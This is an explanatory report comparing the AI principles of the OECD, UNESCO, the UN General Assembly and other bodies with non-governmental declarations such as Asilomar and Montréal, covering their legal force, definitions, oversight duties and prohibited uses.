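# International Principles for Responsible AI: What They Say and Where They Differ

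## What are international AI principles, and what force do they have?

International AI principles are published lists of values and duties for the people and organisations that develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2019 governments have agreed on several of these lists, or principle sets, through international bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries; the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO); the G20 and G7 groups of large economies; and the UN General Assembly. Researchers and campaign groups have written others.

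The intergovernmental sets of principles are soft law, meaning that states accept them politically but no court can enforce them. Their influence still varies, mostly with what a government had to do to join and whether anyone later checks its compliance.

### Values, principles and policy recommendations

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021, distinguishes values from principles, terms that people who write about AI often use interchangeably. Paragraph 10 describes values as "motivating ideals" behind laws and policies, while principles "unpack the values underlying them more concretely" so that officials can work with them. Paragraph 48 adds policy actions, the steps governments should take to put both into practice.

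It is easy to trace a UNESCO value through a principle to a policy action, although UNESCO does not pair its values and principles one by one. For example, human dignity is a value, and human oversight is a principle under which people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The matching policy action in health care is for governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Hardly any government would object to human dignity, but if a health ministry let software make diagnoses unsupervised, an outsider could show that it had departed from the policy action.

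The OECD works with two layers. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five "values-based principles" for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments alone. The OECD also avoided the word "ethics", which UNESCO put in its title. Ethics rest on values that differ between cultures, according to OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), so the organisation preferred narrower terms such as fairness and transparency. (Whether "fairness" differs any less between cultures is open to doubt.)

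Nearly every set of principles also uses the terms "life cycle" and "AI actor". The life cycle of an AI system runs from design and data collection, through testing and operation, to retirement. An AI actor is anyone who takes an active part in that life cycle. UNESCO's definition is broader than the OECD's and includes end-users, so someone who asks a chatbot a question is an AI actor in UNESCO's sense, with the duties that go with it. The OECD lists the users of AI systems separately from AI actors, so the same person is probably just a "stakeholder" there.

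The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. UNESCO declined to adopt a single definition, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD Council did revise its definition in November 2023, four and a half years after adopting it, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI.

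### Four kinds of document

The OECD Council, which is made up of member governments, adopted the Recommendation on AI at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The recommendation addresses its Adherents, which are the governments that have formally accepted it, whether or not they are OECD members. It also calls on all AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles. The recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best" to implement it. The Council could instead have adopted a "Decision", which is legally binding on every member that does not abstain.

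An Adherent that ignores the recommendation faces some scrutiny but no penalty. An OECD committee must report to the Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision, in May 2024, and at least every ten years after that. There is also a modest incentive to adhere, though it is more than most soft law offers. Adherence is the first of three conditions for joining the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum that joined forces with the OECD in 2024, and members must keep meeting all three, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

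UNESCO recommendations are adopted by its General Conference, where every member state has a seat. The recommendation on AI addresses states both as AI actors and as lawmakers, and offers ethical guidance to everyone else. States should apply it "on a voluntary basis", by legislation if necessary. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it, but not to comply with it. States largely do the monitoring themselves. UNESCO supplies methods, including a "readiness assessment" of how well prepared a country is to govern AI, which it carries out with the government concerned.

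A state's adoption of the UNESCO text is very poor evidence of its conduct. The text opposes the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and for mass surveillance. Yet some of the states that adopted it are known to use AI for mass surveillance, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out the same week. This does not make the text worthless, since a government can sincerely adopt a standard that it does not yet meet.

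The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, requires even less. The United States led the resolution, more than 120 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024. It addresses member states and other stakeholders, and covers only non-military AI. A legal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), observes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no form of international governance. A state that ignores it therefore breaks no rule. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no delegation called for one, and about 70 members did not sponsor it. The American ambassador therefore overstated the agreement in saying that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice".

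Non-governmental declarations have no public authority behind them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles covering research, ethics and long-term risk. Individuals then signed the list. The principles are addressed to researchers, companies and governments, and a signatory who disregards them risks embarrassment at most. Histories of the subject often begin with Asilomar, but Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, begins with the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society text of 2018.

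### How binding law differs

The difference in legal force shows in the wording. The OECD and UNESCO principles often use "should". The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has an AI convention under which each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI systems might interfere with them. The EU's AI Act goes further because it applies directly to companies. It imposes duties that rise with a system's risk, bans some uses such as social scoring, and enforces these rules with fines.

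The convention, however, will bind nobody until enough parties have ratified it. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, that of the European Union, dated 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing. Even once in force, the convention will not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

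This slow progress supports the usual case for soft law. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, argues that non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt and easier to join because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The dates support this. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, a year after a committee decided to form an expert group. UNESCO needed two years from its mandate. The Council of Europe began work in 2019 and opened its convention for signature five years later, but the convention has still not taken effect. The OECD argues that governments can fit non-binding principles to national conditions at a manageable pace. That is true, but the same flexibility also allows governments to do nothing.

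### Which text came from which

The main texts appeared in this order.

| Date | Text or step | Adopting body | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Conference participants | Original text |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD Council | Original text |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 leaders | OECD Recommendation |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO General Conference | Original text |
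| September 2022 | Principles for the UN system's own use of AI | UN Chief Executives Board | UNESCO Recommendation |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders | OECD principles, in part |
| March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | Several earlier initiatives |
| May 2024 | Revised OECD Recommendation | OECD Council | 2019 text |
| July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | UN General Assembly | Follow-up to 78/265 |
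| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | Global Digital Compact of 2024 |

The clearest example of one set of international AI principles being drawn from another is the G20's, which is based on the OECD's. Weeks after the OECD adopted its recommendation, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed principles that the OECD describes as drawn from it. This mattered because the G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered to the OECD recommendation. Through the G20, they have accepted much the same principles without becoming Adherents or taking on the reporting that comes with that status.

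UNESCO's recommendation is also the basis for the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations* (2022), and UNESCO co-led the drafting. The Board brings together the heads of the UN's organisations under the Secretary-General, so its principles concern what UN agencies do with AI and place no demands on governments.

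According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the OECD principles fed into the G7's Hiroshima texts, but those texts are voluntary and address a different audience, the organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. Resolution 78/265 builds on the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts together. Its signature phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", comes from a purely national source, a US executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. China sponsored the follow-up resolution of July 2024, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, and the United States supported it.

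In August 2025, the General Assembly created two institutions, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others meet to discuss policy. It did not issue a new list of principles with them.

This borrowing makes a simple count of documents misleading. The G20 principles are taken from the OECD's, and the UN system's from UNESCO's, so agreement within either pair is not evidence of independent support.

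### How many governments have joined

Forty-two countries adopted the OECD principles at their launch in 2019, 36 of them OECD members, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 the total was 46, made up of all 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). The European Union brought it to 47 in 2024, and the OECD still gave that figure in January 2026. The total has probably risen since, because the OECD records that Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, and a new GPAI member must be an Adherent to the principles.

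UNESCO had 193 member states when it adopted its recommendation, and has 194 now. The recommendation is the most widely adopted of the international texts, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time and took no part in adopting it. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, rejoined in July 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. It remains an OECD Adherent.

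The two totals measure different things, so although people often compare them, they don't show that UNESCO's text has four times the support of the OECD's. Each of the 47 Adherents accepted the OECD recommendation itself, and the nine that are not OECD members had to take an extra step to do so. The 193 were UNESCO's whole membership when its conference adopted its recommendation. K4DD calls them "signatories", although a UNESCO recommendation has no signature procedure. UNESCO's figure is good evidence of reach, especially among poorer countries, few of which have adhered to the OECD text. It is weaker evidence that any particular government intended to act on the recommendation.

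## What do the OECD, UNESCO and UN documents ask for?

The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly all want AI systems that are safe and transparent, respect human rights and stay under human oversight. They differ over how much detail to give, who has to act, and whether any use of AI should be prohibited. The OECD sets out five principles and five recommendations in about three pages. UNESCO's recommendation has more than 120 numbered paragraphs, many of which tell governments to take specific actions. The General Assembly's Resolution 78/265 is eight pages long, and much of it concerns getting the benefits of AI to developing countries.

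### The OECD's ten points

The OECD numbers its five principles 1.1 to 1.5.

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and better protection of nature.
- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should respect all of these and put safeguards in place, such as a capacity for human oversight.
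- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge its output.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage of the life cycle.

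The five recommendations, 2.1 to 2.5, are for governments. Governments should invest in research and build up the data, computing power and connections that AI needs. They should shape rules that help trustworthy systems move from the laboratory into use and that fit with other countries' rules. They should also train people, support workers whom AI displaces, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics. A government could follow all five recommendations without placing new restrictions on AI developers.

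The principles are also heavily qualified. Three of the five include a duty that applies only so far as it is consistent with the "state of the art", and most of the duties depend on context. Duties grow as techniques improve, so a company cannot rely indefinitely on the safeguards of 2019. But where nobody yet knows how to explain a model's output, a developer who offers no explanation has arguably done all that principle 1.3 requires.

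### What the OECD changed in 2024

Before the revision, the OECD (2024) reported to ministers that the 2019 text was still fit for purpose overall. It proposed amendments mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Four of the amendments affect what the principles recommend.

The first concerns false and misleading content. Principle 1.2 now covers "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", and principle 1.4 asks for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity" where technically feasible. The recommendation does not define information integrity, but the report to ministers links it to people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and varied sources. The recommendation also does not settle who decides what counts as misinformation, so a government could cite these clauses to support labelling deepfakes or suppressing its critics.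 The only protection against suppression is a proviso in both clauses about respecting freedom of expression.

The OECD also extended its treatment of misuse in 2024. The 2019 text already said that systems should stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse". The human rights safeguards in principle 1.2 must now also address uses outside the intended purpose and any misuse, whether deliberate or not. A developer whose face-recognition product is used to track protesters can no longer defend itself under the principles by saying that the customer misused it.

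A new clause on control, 1.4(b), is the most important addition for safety. If a system risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", there should be mechanisms to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. The trigger is broad, since undesired behaviour need not have hurt anyone yet. But the clause doesn't specify who or what should override the system. The OECD's summary of the revision describes these steps as happening "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words. A second AI system that shuts down the first would therefore satisfy the literal wording, though the drafters probably didn't intend that.

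The OECD changed very little on the environment. Principle 1.1 already mentioned "protecting natural environments", and the revision added "environmental sustainability" to the list of goals. The report to ministers called this a minor addition and suggested reading the principle as support for energy-efficient AI, although the principle does not mention energy.

The OECD also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle (1.4) to the accountability principle (1.5), sensibly, because they apply to everything. But this removed the only parts of the safety principle that named AI actors as responsible, an effect the OECD did not publicize. Under Principle 1.4, systems now "should be" safe and mechanisms "should be in place", but it does not identify who must ensure this. Principle 1.5 partly makes up for the omission by making AI actors accountable for respecting the other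 principles.

The other edit concerned transparency. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome based on "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 text, everyone affected should get plain information, harmed or not, and it should also cover the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge a result should still get information that enables them to do so, but that information no longer has to be plain.

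### UNESCO's values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO starts from four values: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Some of this is too lofty to check. Paragraph 23, for instance, says such societies need "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity".

UNESCO's ten principles are closer to the OECD's. Six cover subjects that the OECD also covers: safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, human oversight, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. Sustainability is a separate principle, while the OECD gives it only a phrase. The remaining three are proportionality and "do no harm", public awareness and literacy, and governance that adapts and involves many groups. The OECD also addresses public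 skills and cooperation among different groups, but mostly as matters for governments. It has no general principle of proportionality, the rule that a measure must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. UNESCO applies this rule even to the decision to use AI, which needs a justification under paragraph 26.

UNESCO goes well beyond the other texts in its eleven policy areas. These are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Most of their clauses begin with "Member States should", and a fair number describe something an outsider could look for.

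Impact assessment is the most developed of these. UNESCO wants governments to set out a procedure, particularly for public bodies, for predicting how an AI system will affect people's rights, working conditions and the environment. The process should include outside review and some citizen participation. Before releasing a system that may threaten human rights, AI actors should test it broadly, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments should also help write international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Public bodies, companies and civil society groups should consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer.

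In its chapter on gender, UNESCO asks states to set aside public funds for schemes that respond to women's needs, include a gender action plan in their digital policies, and steer public research money towards companies and programmes with clear gender representation. On labour, it lists retraining, safety nets for people who cannot retrain, and changes to the tax system, including new forms of taxation, where automation causes unemployment.

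Under paragraph 120, a developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should keep to them when exporting to a country that has none. Otherwise, a company could sell a monitoring system abroad that its own government would not allow at home. The OECD has no equivalent clause.

UNESCO's recommendation lists so many actions that hardly any government could do them all, and UNESCO does not rank them. A ministry can pick the cheap ones, such as a public-awareness programme, and still say it is implementing the recommendation.

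### What the UN has added

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024) uses stronger verbs for some subjects than for others. The Assembly "resolves" to close the gap in access to AI between and within countries. It "calls upon" states to help developing countries and to stop using certain systems. For nearly every safety measure, it only "encourages" states to act, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

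Paragraph 6 sets out those milder requests in seventeen items. States should promote testing before systems go into use, ways for users and outsiders to report faults and misuse, and watermarks or labels that identify AI-generated content. They should also work against bias in training data and protect privacy during testing. Another item asks for AI that preserves linguistic diversity, with attention to the languages in the training data of large language models. The OECD text has no real counterpart to this item.

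The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply to the UN's own agencies and closely follow UNESCO's list. They split UNESCO's principle of proportionality and "do no harm" into two, keep the seven on safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, oversight, transparency and accountability, and replace those on public literacy and governance with one on inclusion and participation. The omissions make sense, because an agency deciding whether to use AI to sort asylum files is not responsible for educating the public about AI.

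In September 2024 a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General had convened published a further list. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) has five guiding principles:

1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest.
3. Build its governance in step with the governance of data.
4. Make that governance universal and networked, with many kinds of participant.
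5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments.

The Advisory Body's principles resemble the other lists, but they are meant for people who design international institutions and offer an engineer no guidance on making a chatbot safe. When the Advisory Body consulted on a draft, the fifth principle drew the strongest support from governments, companies, academics and civil society. That is perhaps unsurprising, since it is about states honouring commitments they have already made. Many respondents wanted detailed plans for putting the principles into effect, and some asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

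In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, governments made similar commitments on AI. They agreed to assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it more compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2024) had asked the negotiators to build on the human-rights language of resolution 78/265. States also decided in the Compact to set up the global dialogue and the scientific panel, according to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Neither the dialogue nor the panel adds duties for developers. The panel has 40 members (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025).

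### Seven subjects side by side

The table compares the three texts that set out what states and AI actors should do. The numbers refer to principles or paragraphs.

| Subject | OECD recommendation | UNESCO recommendation | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No "unreasonable" safety or security risks; mechanisms to override, repair or retire systems (1.4) | Prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and weaknesses open to attack (27); testable international standards (64) | Encourage testing and risk reduction before use (6b) and reporting of faults and incidents (6c) |
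| Human rights | AI actors respect human rights throughout the life cycle (1.2) | Governments and companies respect human rights (16); states require impact assessments (50, 53) | Respect and protect rights throughout the life cycle; stop using systems that cannot comply (5) |
| Human oversight | One example of a suitable safeguard (1.2b) | A person or legal entity is always responsible (35); humans decide where effects are hard to reverse (26) | Promote oversight, for example through review of automated decisions (6k) |
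| Transparency | Disclose the use of AI; explain outputs "where feasible and useful"; enable challenges (1.3) | Give reasons for decisions that affect rights, and access to staff who can correct them (38) | Promote notice and explanation where systems affect users (6k) |
| Environment | Pursue environmental sustainability as a goal (1.1) | Assess and reduce AI's footprint (84); prefer efficient methods (86) | No separate duty; part of sustainable development |
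| Gender | Reduce gender inequality, among others (1.1) | Dedicated funds and a gender action plan (88); support for women in AI research and business (91, 92) | Adopt specific measures to close the gender digital divide (6p) |
| Labour | Respect labour rights (1.2); training, social protection and a fair transition (2.4) | Retraining, safety nets and possible tax changes (118) | Study effects on jobs and help reduce the harm (6q) |

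UNESCO asks for the most in nearly every row, and by a wide margin on gender and the environment. The OECD asks for almost as much on labour, where it also mentions job quality and consultation between employers and workers.

The documents differ most on the environment. UNESCO wants states and companies to assess AI's carbon emissions, energy use and the effects of mining its raw materials, then reduce the impact. The General Assembly resolution mainly discusses how AI might help protect the environment. A state could build any number of power-hungry data centres without going against anything specific in the resolution.

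### The same word can carry different duties

All three bodies use the same vocabulary, so a table like this makes their texts look more alike than they are. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found the same problem in technical standards, because the organisations that write them have no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

On safety, the OECD asks for systems that "do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". The word "unreasonable" sets a threshold, so a risk can be weighed against the benefit and against what people would do otherwise. UNESCO's paragraph 27 has no such qualifier and says people should avoid unwanted harms and should address, prevent and eliminate them throughout the life cycle.

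Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans, and the software misses one tumour in a hundred where radiologists miss three. The remaining risk looks reasonable under the OECD's principle, since patients are better off than before. But the hospital would still have more to do under a literal reading of UNESCO's paragraph, which calls for eliminating unwanted harms, including each missed tumour.

No hospital could meet that standard, with or without AI, and UNESCO's text is less strict elsewhere. Paragraph 12 refers to "adequate measures" to mitigate risks, and paragraph 50 to prevention, mitigation and monitoring. Paragraph 27 is probably best read as imposing a duty to reduce harm that never ends, while under the OECD's text the duty ends once the risk is reasonable. Even on that reading, the difference would affect, for example, whether a developer that has passed its safety tests has to keep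 paying for improvements.

The documents differ even more on human oversight. The OECD gives it as one example of the safeguards that AI actors should provide in a manner "appropriate to the context". UNESCO treats it chiefly as a matter of responsibility. People may hand a decision to a machine in limited circumstances, but they remain answerable for it. UNESCO also includes oversight by the public, so a human reviewer inside the company would not always be enough. The General Assembly's version is the loosest. Its examples include reviewing automated decisions, offering a human alternative, and providing "effective redress and accountability" for people harmed by a decision, so compensating someone afterwards could count as oversight.

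The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly all support transparency and oversight, but only UNESCO's wording clearly lets a person speak to someone who can change an automated decision. Suppose an automated system rejects a woman's application for housing benefit. The OECD would have the agency give her information that enables her to challenge the result. UNESCO would also give her access to the reasons and a chance to put her case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. The General Assembly encourages her government to promote notice, explanation and some form of oversight, which might mean a human check beforehand or a remedy afterwards.

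UNESCO's principle of fairness is broader than the OECD's. The OECD's principle 1.2 lists fairness with non-discrimination and equality among the values that AI actors should respect. UNESCO also applies fairness to relations between countries, saying that the most technologically advanced have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced and should share the benefits of AI with them. The OECD also wants the benefits shared broadly and fairly, but includes this in its recommendation on jobs and skills. A company that audits its hiring software for bias does much to address fairness in the narrower sense, but doesn't address inequality between countries.

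### How the texts define AI

How a document defines AI also affects which systems its duties cover. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and this definition has had the most influence on law. The OECD reported in 2024 that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had adopted the updated version.

The November 2023 update to the OECD's definition of an AI system added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover generative AI. It also recognised that a system's objectives may be implicit, which suits models that learn from data without anyone writing down their goals, and that some systems keep adapting after deployment. The update changed "real" environments to "physical" environments in the text, partly to match other international texts.

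UNESCO describes AI as a family of technologies instead of giving a single definition. These systems can process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", usually with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. They include machine learning and older techniques such as scheduling, search and optimisation. A program that finds the best timetable for a school could therefore be AI in UNESCO's sense. In the OECD's sense, that would depend on whether the program infers how to produce the timetable or just carries out steps that a programmer laid down.

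UNESCO's 2021 definition of AI still works quite well. It gives "prediction and decision-making" only as examples of what AI produces, so it covers today's chatbots without amendment. Its weakness is that people can disagree about what "resembles intelligent behaviour". A court would struggle to apply that phrase, but this probably does not matter much because no court enforces the document.

Resolution 78/265 does not define AI. It explains only what it means by "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which are civilian systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights. This description does not help a government decide whether a particular piece of software is AI. It also makes the resolution's central aim of promoting such systems hard to oppose, because they are ethical by definition.

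### What the texts forbid

The OECD text does not prohibit any use of AI. The word "not" appears only once in its ten principles and recommendations, in the clause about unreasonable risks, which sets a standard for how systems perform but does not rule out any purpose. The new clause on overriding and decommissioning comes closest to a prohibition. It calls for the means to stop a misbehaving system "as needed" but does not specify when that would be.

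The OECD principles have no explicit rule against social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, so one Adherent can outlaw it while another permits it. The OECD left this open deliberately, and contrasts its principles with "more prescriptive" initiatives. One can still argue that the principles ban some uses by implication. Principle 1.2 asks AI actors to respect privacy, dignity and freedom, and it is hard to see how social scoring could meet that standard. But a critic would have to make that argument anew for each scheme, and the government could reply that its scheme has appropriate safeguards.

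UNESCO's recommendation does name specific uses to avoid. Under paragraph 26, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is the clearest red line in any of the texts, but it has two weaknesses. The recommendation does not define social scoring or mass surveillance, so a government with cameras on every street can describe them as ordinary policing. It also uses "should not" for these practices, although the general rule earlier in the same paragraph has the stronger wording that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights".

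The words "as a rule" in paragraph 36, on life-and-death decisions, allow exceptions that UNESCO does not list. An automatic emergency brake in a car might be one, because no human could decide in time. Paragraph 26 is broader and says humans should make the final decision wherever the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. That would cover many decisions that cause no deaths, such as deporting someone or removing a child from a family.

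UNESCO also has several limits that get less attention:

- Public authorities should assess their existing and planned AI systems, and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human-rights obligations (paragraph 57).
- States should not give AI systems legal personality, so that responsibility always stays with people or organisations (paragraph 68).
- Nobody should use AI where it does disproportionate damage to the environment (paragraph 86).

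Paragraph 57 may well be the most useful of these because it includes a procedure. A journalist can ask a ministry whether it has carried out the assessment, which UNESCO says should be transparent.

Paragraph 5 of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 sets a general test instead of naming specific uses. It calls on states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human-rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights. The word "cease" extends the call to systems already in operation.

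The impossibility test rules out very few systems, because almost any system, including software that recognises faces in a crowd, can be run lawfully by someone, somewhere, for some purpose. The undue risk test covers more systems, but the Assembly does not explain "undue" and gives no institution the job of deciding. Paragraph 5 also covers only the use of such systems, although the resolution elsewhere counts design, sale and procurement as stages of the life cycle. A company that builds an abusive system and sells it abroad is therefore outside this request.

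Suppose a city's police force wants live face recognition on every public camera, with a record of where each resident goes. Under UNESCO's text, it should not do this if the project counts as mass surveillance, as most people would agree it does. Under the UN resolution, the police could argue that the software can be operated lawfully, and the dispute would then be about whether the risk to residents' rights is undue. Under the OECD's principles, the project could in theory go ahead if it respected privacy, had suitable safeguards, was disclosed to the public and could be switched off. In all three cases, the government that employs the police would interpret the text.

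## What do non-governmental value sets add?

Non-governmental value sets mainly add blunt duties. The OECD's principles call for a way to shut down a misbehaving AI system but don't say when to use it. In October 2018, a coalition of campaign groups had already said that institutions must terminate any system that humans can no longer control. Non-governmental sets also cover subjects that governments mostly kept out of their shared texts, including weapons, competition between developers and AI that surpasses people. Since 2025, campaigners have focused less on values and more on limiting what companies may build.

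### The sets of 2016 to 2020

| Set | Published | Who wrote it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Aligned Design | Draft 2016, first edition 2019 | IEEE, an international association of engineers | Volunteer committees and public comment |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute and its conference guests | Surveys and votes at an invited conference |
| Toronto Declaration | May 2018 | Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups | Drafting by human-rights specialists |
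| Universal Guidelines for AI | October 2018 | The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition | Short comment period, then endorsements |
| Montréal Declaration | December 2018 | 18 people, nearly all at Quebec institutions | About 15 workshops with over 500 people |
| Rome Call for AI Ethics | February 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body | Signing ceremony with companies and officials |

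The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have the most clauses without an intergovernmental counterpart. Under Principle 5, teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Teams that fear falling behind competitors have an obvious reason to skip tests, but the OECD, UNESCO and General Assembly texts have no equivalent clause. Under Principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

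Principle 19, "capability caution", advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since experts do not agree on any. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) quotes one signatory, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, who accepted the wording but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view, arguing that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Weld's worry about jobs still stands, but his objection about timing is harder to defend now. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a pause, according to the *Statement* (2026) of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights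 group that said it distrusted the companies but took the danger seriously.

Two more principles deal with very advanced systems. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself. Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone rather than one country or organisation. Neither principle rules out the technology, but the institute has since taken a stricter position.

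The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) are twelve short clauses on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a prison sentence. They state that everyone has a right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, and a right to "a final determination made by a person". They bar any institution from running a secret profiling system and any national government from keeping "a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents".

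This last clause is clearer than UNESCO's line against social scoring because it specifies which kind of score is prohibited. It is also narrower, since a city could score its residents without breaching it. The Public Voice said in an explanatory memorandum that it left out companies because competition and regulation might restrain a private score, while nothing would restrain a government's.

The memorandum softens the right to a human decision in cases such as self-driving cars, which cannot wait for a human to approve each turn. In those cases, it becomes a right to have a human assess what went wrong. The memorandum also toughens the clause on assessment before deployment, saying that if the assessment finds substantial risks, "the project should not move forward". Under the OECD's principles, a developer who found such risks could continue while managing them, provided they were not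 "unreasonable".

The twelfth clause gives an institution an "affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once human control is no longer possible. But by then the institution may be unable to turn the system off. The rule would be more useful if it applied earlier, when engineers design the system, and later campaigners rewrote it that way.

CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the OECD, announced a plan in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) to propose the Guidelines as a reference for the OECD's own work. The OECD's 2019 principles contained no termination duty, and the OECD added a clause on overriding and decommissioning systems only in 2024.

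*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) is longer and stranger, with ten principles and about 60 clauses. It says AI must serve the well-being of "all sentient beings", which includes animals. It also says that people have a right to disconnect in their private lives, that what they do online should count as labour that creates value, and that developers should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look like people or animals. UNESCO says that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions "as a rule", but the Declaration allows no exceptions for killing: "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings". It also considers it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm whose misuse is both likely and dangerous.

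However, the Montréal text is weaker than UNESCO's on accountability. If a reliable system causes harm while someone uses it as intended, under the declaration it is "not reasonable to place blame" on its developers or users. UNESCO insists that a person or legal entity is always responsible. The two positions may be compatible, since blame is not quite the same as legal responsibility, but a patient injured by a well-tested diagnostic tool would prefer UNESCO's.

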